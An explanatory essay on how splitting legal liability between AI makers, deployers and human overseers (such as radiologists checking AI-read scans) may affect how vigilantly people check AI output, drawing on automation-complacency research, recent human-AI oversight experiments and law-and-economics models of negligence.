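# How dividing responsibility between people and AI assistants changes human vigilance

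## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of AI means having a person check, approve or override what an AI system does. Hospitals, airlines, car makers and software firms rely on it because their systems still make mistakes. When the person also misses a mistake and it causes harm, responsibility may fall on that person, their employer or the company that built the AI, or be divided among them. Courts and legislatures mostly treat this choice as a matter of fairness and compensating victims. But it may also affect how carefully people check, since those who expect to answer for an error could plausibly look harder for it.

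Suppose a radiologist reads chest CT scans with the help of an AI. The software has gone through one patient's scan and marked nothing. The radiologist looks, agrees and signs the report. The scan did show a tumour, and by the time another doctor finds it the patient is beyond treatment. The family can sue the radiologist, who signed; the hospital, which bought the software and decides how many scans a radiologist gets through in a day; or the company that made the software. Put the loss at $100,000. (A court would usually award far more for a death, but the round number keeps the arithmetic easy.)

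Now suppose the law changes so that the maker pays $60,000 of any such loss and the radiologist, who used to pay all of it, pays $40,000. The natural guess seems to be that the radiologist will examine the next scan less carefully, but they could also examine it more carefully if fear of a lawsuit was the reason they deferred to the software.

Changes of this kind are under discussion. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between hospitals and AI companies. Anderson says that in most US states the health care provider is the liable party when an AI tool contributes to harm. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability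 shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association wants the makers to bear the loss, along with hospitals and insurers where they require a particular product.

### Who checks, and what checking costs

The *overseer* is the person who checks, approves or can override what the AI does, here the radiologist. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight staff from the user who operates the system, but the radiologist is both, as is a driver with automated steering or a programmer who approves AI-written code. The *maker* develops and sells the AI system. The *deployer* is the hospital, airline or other organization that puts it into use and usually employs the overseer.

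*Precaution*, or care, is anything a party spends money, time or effort on to make harm less likely. Attention counts, because an extra minute on one scan leaves a minute less for the next. The maker can take precautions too, for instance by training the software on more small tumours. Economists call a situation in which two parties can each reduce the chance of harm *bilateral precaution*. A party's *liability share* is the fraction of the loss it must bear. The overseer's share is written α, and it is 0.4 under the changed law above. *Moral hazard* is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and nobody can observe the care. It is an obvious worry here because a signed report looks the same after a ten-second glance as after a three-minute search.

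*Vigilance* is sustained attention to signs that the AI has erred. Overseers show it by checking for errors and catching them. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer detects and stops. If an AI tool misses 50 tumours in a year and the hospital's radiologists find 35 of them, their catch rate for missed tumours is 70%. The overseer is rarely the only one who might notice an error. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists "catch opportunity" among the factors in a clinical tool's legal risk, and includes the patient and other systems among those that might catch an error.

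A catch rate has to be read alongside the number of false alarms. For example, a radiologist who sent every patient for a biopsy would miss almost nothing but do a great deal of harm.

Research on automation often describes two kinds of failure. A person makes an *omission error* by missing a problem that the machine failed to flag, as in the radiologist's case. A person makes a *commission error* by following wrong advice from the machine, for example by operating on a shadow that the software has marked as cancer. Psychologists trace such errors to *automation complacency*, which is reduced monitoring of a machine that is usually right, and to *automation bias*, which is using the machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

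### Four things called responsibility

"The radiologist is responsible" can mean that the radiologist is legally liable and must pay, or that the hospital or the licensing board may discipline them. It can also mean that checking the scan is the radiologist's job, or that the radiologist feels responsible for the patient.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish similar kinds of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Their *role-responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, including the duty to check. They treat legal liability separately. Moral responsibility includes being open to moral sanction, which is close to professional discipline, though a licensing board can also end a career. They also include causal responsibility, which is very broad, because anything counts as a cause if it is a necessary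 element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The software's silence and the radiologist's quick look both qualify. But the software can bear only causal responsibility and assigned tasks, because it is not a legal person and, on their account, cannot choose to act otherwise, so the blame has to fall on people or institutions.

The four headings don't cover the feeling of being responsible. That feeling matters a good deal here, because a radiologist at the end of a long shift may respond to it more than to a distant lawsuit.

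Liability, the duty to do a task and accountability can shift separately. The American Medical Association's proposal would remove doctors' liability in some cases but leave them with the duty to read the scan. A hospital that pays an entire judgment can still dismiss the employee who signed. With malpractice insurance, the insurer normally pays the family, but the doctor still faces higher premiums, a bad year and perhaps a report to the licensing board. What remains is mostly *accountability* in the psychologists' sense, the expectation of having to justify one's conduct or results to someone who can reward or punish.

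European law requires people to oversee some AI systems but has no matching rule on who pays for harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for another. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier for claimants to prove that a product was defective, but it deals with what makers owe and assigns no share of liability to the overseer.

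People who oversee an automated system can feel less responsible even as it becomes safer. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a person who monitors an autonomous delivery drone. If the system blocks the most dangerous control options, crashes become less likely, but the overseer's actions have less effect on whether the drone crashes. The overseer then has less moral responsibility and, in extreme cases, serves only as a scapegoat.

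A lawsuit over heart screening in Alabama shows how a necessary check can be left undone when organisations share the work. HeartWise supplied screening software to a clinic owned by two doctors. In 2015 the clinic tested Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect. The software's report put his heart ultrasound in the normal range, but within weeks he died of a different congenital heart condition from his father's. According to the 2023 ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia), HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic. One of the clinic's doctors reviewed the report, but testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died.

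The outcome was more mixed than Bettelheim suggests in describing it as a win for the developer, whose licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise, for several reasons, but revived a fraud claim against the company over its statements about the programme. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors on procedural grounds, without deciding whether they had been careless.

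### How the law divides a loss

Most of these disputes depend on whether someone was negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. The standard is objective. In English law, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), a court compares the doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession, and a wrong choice is not negligent if it was a reasonable one. American lawyers often use the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L. Suppose a second look at a scan would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 loss. P times L is $100, so reasonable care requires the second look if it costs $60 of the radiologist's time, but not if it costs $150.

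Other rules cover cases where more than one party was careless. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, sort them into rules about the victim's own fault and rules about several defendants. The table applies them all to one hypothetical case, in which the patient ignored two letters asking for a repeat scan and a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the patient, 50% to the radiologist and 30% to the maker. The first two rows leave out the patient's fault, and the last two assume pure comparative negligence.

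| Rule | What it provides | On a loss of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A party pays for the harm whether or not it took care | If the rule applies to the maker, the maker pays $100,000 however carefully it tested the software |
| Negligence | A party pays only if its care fell below the required standard | A radiologist who alone was careless pays $100,000; a careful one pays nothing |
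| Contributory negligence | Any fault on the victim's side bars recovery | The family recovers nothing |
| Pure comparative negligence | The victim's share of fault reduces recovery | The family recovers $80,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence (50% bar) | As above, but a victim with half the fault or more recovers nothing | The family recovers $80,000; with the patient at 50% it would recover nothing |
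| Several (proportionate) liability | Each defendant pays only its own share | The radiologist owes $50,000 and the maker $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The victim may collect everything due from any one defendant at fault | The family may collect the full $80,000 from the radiologist alone, or from the maker alone |

Even under strict product liability, the family usually has to show a defect, which is hard when the product is software that is right most of the time. The rules on a victim's fault matter to oversight when the overseer is also the one who gets hurt. This is true of a driver who was supposed to be watching the road while the car steered, but not of a patient, who does not check scans.

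The table also shows that a share of fault and a share of the bill are different quantities. Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example: under joint and several liability, a defendant with 1% of the fault can owe $99,000 of a $100,000 loss if the victim has another 1% and the remaining defendant has no money. Contracts can also change who pays. Makers may write indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's proposed framework targets these clauses. So a statement such as "the overseer carries 40% of the responsibility" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the 40% refers to the jury's finding or to the money, and who ultimately pays.

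### Does blame sharpen attention?

One intuition is that people take more care when they bear some of the loss from their mistakes. Extra care takes effort, and a radiologist gains nothing from it if the whole loss falls on somebody else. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, finds this reasoning behind the laws that require a human in the loop. The person is there to correct the machine and take the responsibility, and has an incentive to make the system safer. Opponents of doctors' liability also argue from incentives, but they apply the argument to the tool's maker. According to Tanner, the American Medical Association argues that accountability should go to whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

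The opposing intuition is that nobody can make people stay attentive. People who watch a machine that is almost always right tend to drift, whatever they stand to lose, and the law cannot restore their attention at the moment the machine fails. Holding them liable then only determines who pays. Htin calls an overseer in this position a "liability sponge" and adds that some checks are beyond anyone's ability. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns in the pixels that no human eye can see, a doctor cannot verify them.

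Either view can explain the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Someone who believes in incentives would say the driver made a choice that a stronger fear of punishment might have prevented. Htin sees the same behaviour as how people's brains respond when their only task is to monitor a reliable machine. It matters which explanation is right and how far it applies beyond this driver.

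The argument from inattention has a gap, however. Even if nobody can decide to be alert on the hundredth scan of the day, a radiologist can decide that morning to read each scan before opening the AI's result, or can refuse a list that is too long. A hospital can also shorten the list. Liability might change those decisions without changing moment-to-moment attention. It would then matter a great deal whether the radiologist was blamed or the hospital that sets the hours.

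Blame might also change behaviour for the worse. In a study described in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), mock jurors considered a case in which the AI flagged a lung cancer, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient died. They sided against the radiologist 78.7% of the time, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. A radiologist who learns of this has a reason to go along with whatever the software flags, or to order another scan. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the study, worries about this kind of defensive medicine. An overseer who never contradicts the AI's alarms will catch none of the false ones, so heavier liability could in principle reduce the share of false alarms that overseers catch.

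The size and direction of the effect matter because safety arguments often treat the human check as a barrier between the AI's errors and the people they could hurt. The formal version, a *safety case*, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the software misses a tumour in one scan out of 1,000. If radiologists catch 90% of those misses, one scan in 10,000 ends with an undetected tumour. If they catch 50%, the rate is one in 2,000, five times as high, even though the software hasn't changed. Now suppose a hospital measured the 90% figure while its radiologists carried the liability, then signed a contract moving the loss to the software's maker. The hospital would need a reason to think the figure still held.

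## How people watch a machine that is usually right

If the hospital's radiologists catch fewer of the software's misses in the year after the contract changes, the contract may not be the cause. People watch differently when a machine is also checking, even if the rules on fault stay the same, so a hospital has to separate that change from any effect of liability.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

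The clearest measurement of the change comes from a flight simulation of the late 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights, which took a little over an hour in all. Their main job was to use a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on their aircraft's symbol. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in total. If nobody responded to a gauge within ten seconds, it returned to normal.

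Half the students had an automated aid that announced events on the screen and recommended a response. The other half faced the same events without it. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could miss events or recommend the wrong response, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong response to six others.

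Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students caught 59% of these events with the aid and 97% without it. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for students with the aid, but only 59% fits the averages.) These were strictly omission errors, because Skitka counted pressing any button, even the wrong one, as noticing the event. Commission errors were more common, with students following an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, although the instrument that contradicted the aid was on the same screen.

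Still, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates held, such an aid would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. But this calculation weights every event equally, and in a hospital, 11 more correct readings of harmless shadows may not make up for two missed tumours.

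An average can hide this kind of loss in current systems too. *Default judgments* are rulings against defendants who never answered the claim, and reviewers check that the claimant's paperwork supports them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over a quarter. A court that tracked only these two gains would not learn how many of the assistant's mistakes its reviewers caught.

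### Trust and the feeling of responsibility

The students in Skitka's experiment missed events even though, on average, they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when both figures were 94%. Too much trust therefore doesn't easily explain the misses, because someone who believes that an aid misses nearly one event in five has good reason to check the gauges.

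Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −.35) and fewer commission errors (−.44). Doubt seems to have protected individuals somewhat, but the group as a whole trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted and still missed two events in five.

Skitka also asked whether the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the map. Students who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (.44) and many more commission errors (.66). Nothing in the experiment had shifted any liability. The students were there for course credit, and nobody had offered to blame the aid, but some still felt that it had taken over part of the job. A law that leaves α at 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the overseer feels fully responsible, and feeling less responsible may reduce checking.

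It is less clear that the feeling caused the errors. The correlations come from 39 students who answered after the session, and students who remembered ignoring the gauges might have described that as off-loading responsibility. Students' belief that the aid made them more accurate had nearly the same correlations, .44 and .59, so both questions may have measured a general habit of relying on the aid.

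### The same pattern with language models

The students in Skitka's study could check the aid at a glance. Checking a chatbot's reasoning or an agent's work usually takes longer, and the same pattern appears in recent experiments on these tasks, with some important exceptions.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems across three experiments. Some could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the experimenters secretly controlled. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They chose to consult it on more than half of the trials. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own outlet, that those who consulted it adopted its wrong answers over 80% of the time. Using it also made people more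 confident, even when their answers were wrong.

What people see affects how much harm a wrong answer does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several versions of a fact-checking assistant. The versions that helped raters most when the assistant was right also hurt them most when it was wrong. A version that showed only the evidence, without a verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant would have been right and did no harm where it would have been wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and made no reliable difference on the rest. So an AI's mistakes often, but not always, make people less accurate. Even a person who does no worse on those mistakes may add little as a check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people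 who worked with a language model were more accurate than the model alone.

The failures with agents look different, because most people do check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, one the automatic tests didn't catch. The experimenters had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

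Dissanayake's participants went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures. Surveys in which people say they check are therefore hard to interpret, since most of these participants could have said the same. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans and found that awareness of AI mistakes was high and that many people reported checking.

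A plausible account of the work can mislead the overseer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, with 12 people in each, on an agent that browses the web. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. In the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy hardly changed (73% with the old display, 77% with the new), but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

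People also have trouble knowing when to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw no information about the model's uncertainty checked its wrong answers no more often than its right ones. When the display showed how uncertain the model was about the answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for only 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% of the right ones.

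These experiments provide limited evidence about how people watch a machine that is *usually* right. Dissanayake's agent failed, silently or visibly, on four tasks out of six, and half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin's last study were wrong, so nobody could have grown used to a long run of success. The closest thing to a test is in the coding study, where participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop means little, but decades of research on automation would predict a drop.

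### Why people stop looking

Much of that research goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. Psychologists have since offered several explanations of what goes wrong, which differ on whether someone with more to lose would do better.

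Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) pointed to *competition for attention*. They gave people several flight tasks at once and automated one of them. People missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing, but they had no such trouble when monitoring was their only task. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention, and noted that experts are susceptible too. Skitka's results fit this account only in part. The students also had to track a target with a joystick, and if the aid had let them move attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, but they didn't.

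Incentives can help somewhat. A radiologist who is held responsible for missed tumours can spend more time on scans and less on paperwork, although the paperwork then suffers, and a hospital can take the paperwork away altogether. But an incentive can't do much for someone who looks straight at a problem without noticing it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest CT for nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla in the scan, even though many had looked directly at it.

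Shin found something similar in AI models. When asked for a detailed work-up of a nodule, GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in 8% of 64 written cases, but it mentioned nearly all of them when asked for every significant finding. If the radiologist is also thinking about nodules, the radiologist and the AI can both miss the second finding. In a 24-case test, a second AI given open-ended instructions caught every omitted finding, which suggests that a deployer could prevent some of these omissions by changing the question.

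People may also check less as a *rational response to rare errors*, rather than because their attention fails. Checking takes effort, and it finds a mistake less often as errors become rarer. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of Dissanayake's interviewees said, and a participant in the coding study said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Incentives could have the most effect under this explanation, because a larger share of liability makes each check worth more to the overseer. The explanation also predicts that students with nothing to lose would be careless, so Skitka's results can't refute it.

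Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Glancing at a gauge takes little effort, so a student who thought the aid missed a fifth of events should have found it worthwhile. One correct task is also a weak reason to stop worrying about an agent that has just failed. An overseer who wrongly feels sure that the work is correct will see little point in checking it again, however liable they are for errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and feedback improved scores, but wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy.

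The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect a signal over time. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that detection also falls as the signal becomes rarer. Both of Skitka's groups did the task for an hour, so time alone can't explain the gap between them, but rarity might. Students without the aid had to notice an event about every 40 seconds, while students who relied on the aid to announce events had to notice an unannounced one only about every 11 minutes.

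*Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematical treatment of such tasks, distinguishes between *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell a real signal from noise, and the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. Fear of a lawsuit can lower a radiologist's criterion, so that the radiologist catches more but also raises more false alarms. Fear seems much less likely to restore sensitivity for hours at a stretch. The employer has better options, such as shortening shifts or planting known errors among the real cases so that there is more to find.

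*Loss of skill* leaves the least room for improvement at the moment of checking, because the threat of a lawsuit won't help a beginner find a defect they don't know how to spot. Loss of skill can't explain Skitka's results, since the students had learned the task minutes earlier, but it could matter a great deal over a career. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it. In the coding study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

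Liability could still give radiologists a reason to keep up their skills by reading some scans without the software. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Once such a person becomes the overseer, bearing more of the loss can make them more anxious about missing an error without making them better at finding it.

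## How fault rules set the care each side takes

The economic theory of accident law starts by assuming a simpler person than the one psychologists study. This person never gets tired or distracted, and checks the AI's work only when they gain more from checking than they lose by it. Real overseers aren't like this, but the simplification lets economists work out what behavior each liability rule rewards. Experiments can then show how far real people respond to those incentives.

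The case behind the Learned Hand formula was about an absent overseer. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (Feldman and Frost, 1998) describes how a tug's crew retied an unattended barge badly in New York Harbor. The barge drifted away, hit a tanker and sank. In 1947 Judge Hand found that an attendant would have prevented the sinking. He held the barge's owner negligent because hiring one for the day would have cost less than the expected loss. The tug's crew had also been careless, so either side could have saved the barge.

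### Two precautions and one loss

Feldman and Frost credit John Brown with the first formal model of accidents like this, published in 1973. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) extended the model to cover how often people engage in a risky activity as well as how careful they are. Both works deal with an injurer and a victim, but the same mathematics applies to a maker and an overseer if the law divides a client's or patient's loss between them.

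Let x be what the maker spends on precautions and y what the overseer spends, and let L(x, y) be the expected loss, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Society bears all three costs, so the best outcome is the one that minimises

x + y + L(x, y).

At the minimum, the last dollar spent on either precaution reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Economists write these *first-order conditions* as

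1 + ∂L/∂x = 0 and 1 + ∂L/∂y = 0,

where ∂L/∂x is the change in expected loss per extra dollar from the maker while the overseer's spending stays the same. Some accidents still happen at this point, because preventing them would cost more than they do.

Many precautions are simpler, yes-or-no choices. Suppose an AI tool prepares tax returns and an accountant approves each one. A serious error costs the client $400. The maker can test each return for $10 by recalculating the result with a second program. The accountant can check each return against the client's documents, which takes $8 worth of time.

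| Precautions | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Maker's test only | 5% | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Accountant's check only | 4% | $16 | $8 | $24 |
| Both | 1% | $4 | $18 | $22 |

Both should take care, since that gives the lowest total, $22. But each precaution saves less when the other is in place. The check saves $24 on an untested return and $16 on a tested one, and the test saves $20 without a check and $12 with one.

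### Why a fixed split fails

Suppose the law makes the accountant pay a fixed share α of every loss and the maker pay the rest, whatever either of them did. If the maker has tested the return, the accountant's check reduces the expected loss by $16, but the accountant saves only α times that amount. The check costs $8, so it is worth it to the accountant only if α is at least 0.5. If the accountant checks, the maker's test reduces the expected loss by $12, and the maker saves 1 − α times that amount. The test costs $10, so it is worth it to the maker only if α is at most about 0.17, and no value of α meets both conditions.

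If α is below a third, the accountant never checks and the maker tests, at a total cost of $30. If α is above a half, the accountant always checks and the maker never tests, at a total cost of $24. Between a third and a half, either outcome is possible, because each party takes care only if the other doesn't.

A share of 40%, like the radiologist's under the changed law, falls in this middle range. An accountant with that share checks the return if they believe it is untested, because they expect checking to save them $9.60, but not if they believe the maker has tested it, because the expected saving is then only $6.40. So cutting the overseer's share from 100% to 40% might change nothing or end the checking, depending on what the overseer believes about the maker. If the accountant wrongly believes that the maker has tested the return, neither of them takes care and the total cost rises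 to $40.

Who moves first also matters. If the accountant can see whether the maker has tested, the maker does better by not testing, because the accountant then checks. The maker expects to pay $9.60 this way, compared with $22 if it tested and the accountant relied on the test.

Whether fixed shares fail depends partly on the size of the loss. With $400 at stake, the accountant takes care only if she bears at least 50% of the loss, and the maker only if it bears at least 83%, which adds up to more than the whole. If the error cost $1,000, they would need to bear only 20% and 33%, so both would take care at any α between 0.2 and about 0.67. A fixed split can work once the loss reaches about $533. It therefore seems too strong to say that sharing a loss always makes people careless, since even a modest share can be enough when the loss is large and care costs little.

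But this applies only to whether the accountant checks at all. The accountant also chooses how long to spend on each document, and in the model no division of the loss leads both the accountant and the maker to take efficient care. An accountant who bears a share α keeps checking until 1 + α ∂L/∂y = 0, which matches the efficient condition only if α is 1. The maker's choice matches it only if α is 0. With any share in between, both stop too early, even when neither would skip the precaution entirely.

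### What a finding of fault adds

Suppose the maker pays for every error unless the accountant failed to check, in which case the accountant pays the whole loss. An accountant who checks spends $8 and owes nothing. One who doesn't check expects to pay $20 even if the maker has tested the return, so the accountant checks. The maker knows this, and so expects to pay for any errors the accountant misses. It expects to spend $14 if it tests ($10 for the test and $4 in losses) and $16 if it doesn't, so it tests.

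The reverse rule also leads both sides to take care. If the accountant pays unless the maker failed to test, the maker tests because $10 is less than $16. The accountant then checks because $12 is less than $20.

Negligence rules can generally lead both parties to take efficient care if courts set the required level of care at the efficient level. When one party meets that standard, the other pays the whole loss if they fall short, so they can't gain from being careless. They also have no reason to exceed the standard, since the extra care would cost more than it saved. Both parties taking the required care is therefore an *equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither can do better by changing their behaviour alone. *Comparative Vigilance* (Feldman and Singh, 2009) adds that under comparative negligence this is the only equilibrium. If both parties are careless, either can escape the entire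 loss by becoming careful.

Each side's incentive to take care depends little on who pays for the loss that remains when both are careful. In the tax example, the law could divide the remaining $4 in any way, or even leave it with the client, and both would still take care. The accountant would pay at most $12 after checking, compared with $20 after not checking, and checks because of that difference. The maker would pay at most $14 after taking care, compared with $16 otherwise.

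The American Medical Association has proposed protecting doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended. If intended use includes a proper check, and a court can tell whether the doctor made one, this protection need not make doctors less careful. If it also covers doctors who only glance at the scan, it removes the incentive that liability gave them to check properly.

Setting the right standard is hard because the court has to consider what both parties could have done. Feldman and Frost give an example of a $100 expected loss that either party could prevent alone, the defendant for $30 or the victim for $25. A court that looks only at the defendant will find negligence, since $30 is less than $100, and defendants will then spend $30 to prevent losses that victims could have prevented for $25. A court could make the same mistake with an overseer by requiring a check that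 a cheaper fix by the maker would have made unnecessary.

Shavell also showed that drivers who take due care aren't liable for the accidents they still cause, so liability gives them no reason to drive fewer miles. To get both parties to choose the right amount of activity, a rule would have to make each of them bear the whole loss, and Shavell proved that no rule for dividing losses can do that. Fault rules likewise give people no reason to change anything else that the standard of care leaves out. If courts examine how an accountant checked one return but never ask how many the accountant approved that day, the rule does nothing to keep the number down.

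### When the court can't see the care

An overseer's care is extremely hard to observe, because attention may leave no trace. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the general case in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), where several people each make an effort that nobody else can observe and share the joint result. He proved that if they always divide the whole result among themselves, no way of dividing it gives everyone the right incentive. Each person bears the full burden of their own effort, so each would need to receive its full benefit, which is impossible when they have to share that benefit with the others.

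Holmström's solution was to stop requiring the shares to add up to one. In the tax example, the law could make the maker and the accountant each pay $400 for every error that reaches a client. The client would receive $400 and the state would keep the other $400. The accountant would then compare $12 with $20, and the maker $14 with $16, so both would take care without a court having to find out who had done what. Feldman and Singh note that this "both pay full costs" rule lies outside ordinary liability law, which only divides a loss. Its weakness is that the maker and the accountant would owe $800 between them for a $400 error, so both would gain by together paying the client $500 to keep quiet.

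A court that sees only a pressed "approve" button can't tell whether the accountant checked, which is the problem Holmström describes. Suppose the rule is that the maker pays unless the accountant failed to check. The court can enforce only a duty to press the button, so the accountant presses it without looking. The maker pays for every error and runs its test, and the total cost is $30. If the court instead treats every error as proof that the accountant didn't check, the accountant pays every time. The accountant then checks, the maker stops testing, and the total cost is $24. Although both versions of the rule refer to fault, they in effect fix the accountant's share of the loss at 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

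Better records would help even if they were imperfect. Suppose the software logs which documents the accountant opened, and the logs let a court identify 40% of the accountants who skipped the check. If the court never blames a careful accountant, skipping costs an accountant 40% of $20, or $8, which is just enough to make the check worthwhile. A higher detection rate would leave some margin.

Courts can also wrongly blame an accountant who did check. This is unfair to the accountant, and it can make the AI less safe because the maker avoids a loss it should have paid. If this happens in more than one case in six, the maker's $10 test saves it less than $10, and it stops testing.

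### Courts that misjudge care

The economic argument for comparative negligence depends largely on courts making mistakes. If they never did, everyone would meet the standard of care, courts would rarely need to divide a loss by relative fault, and comparative negligence would have no clear advantage over older rules.

Under ordinary negligence, falling slightly short of the required care can make an accountant liable for the whole loss instead of none of it. If the court might misjudge how much care the accountant took, it makes sense to do more than the law requires, such as checking documents twice when once would be enough and writing a page of notes to prove it.

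David Haddock and Christopher Curran (1985) were among the first to analyse comparative negligence in Brown's framework. Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen (1986) then argued that when courts judge care imperfectly and the two parties are in similar positions, dividing the loss by relative fault reduces wasteful caution, because someone who falls slightly short of the standard pays only part of the loss. Daniel Rubinfeld (1987) added that taking care is more burdensome for some people than for others. A single standard is therefore too strict for some and too lenient for others, and a penalty that varies with the degree of fault can partly allow for these differences.

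*Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence* argues more specifically that comparative negligence acts as a buffer when courts demand too much care, because parties then violate the standard only when doing so is socially desirable. When courts demand too little, all the negligence rules perform alike. Courts seem quite likely to demand too much of overseers. After an accident, it is easy to say that the accountant should have read every line, even if doing that for every return would leave no reason to use the software.

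The main objection to comparative negligence is that liability changes more gradually with care, which also weakens the incentive to be careful. Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar (2003) ran simulations with different degrees of uncertainty about the evidence and found that comparative negligence sometimes did worse than the older rules. Two slightly careless parties can cause more harm than one very careless party. The court also has to decide how careless each party was, which is harder than deciding whether they were careless at all, especially when the evidence is a log of button presses.

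### Sharing the loss between careful parties

A well-tested AI with a diligent overseer will still sometimes cause harm. Traditional rules put the whole loss on one party, and which one depends on the rule rather than on how careful each was. Some legal scholars consider this unfair, and Feldman and Singh note that courts and juries in France, Germany, Japan and the United States have tended to split losses even between parties who did nothing wrong.

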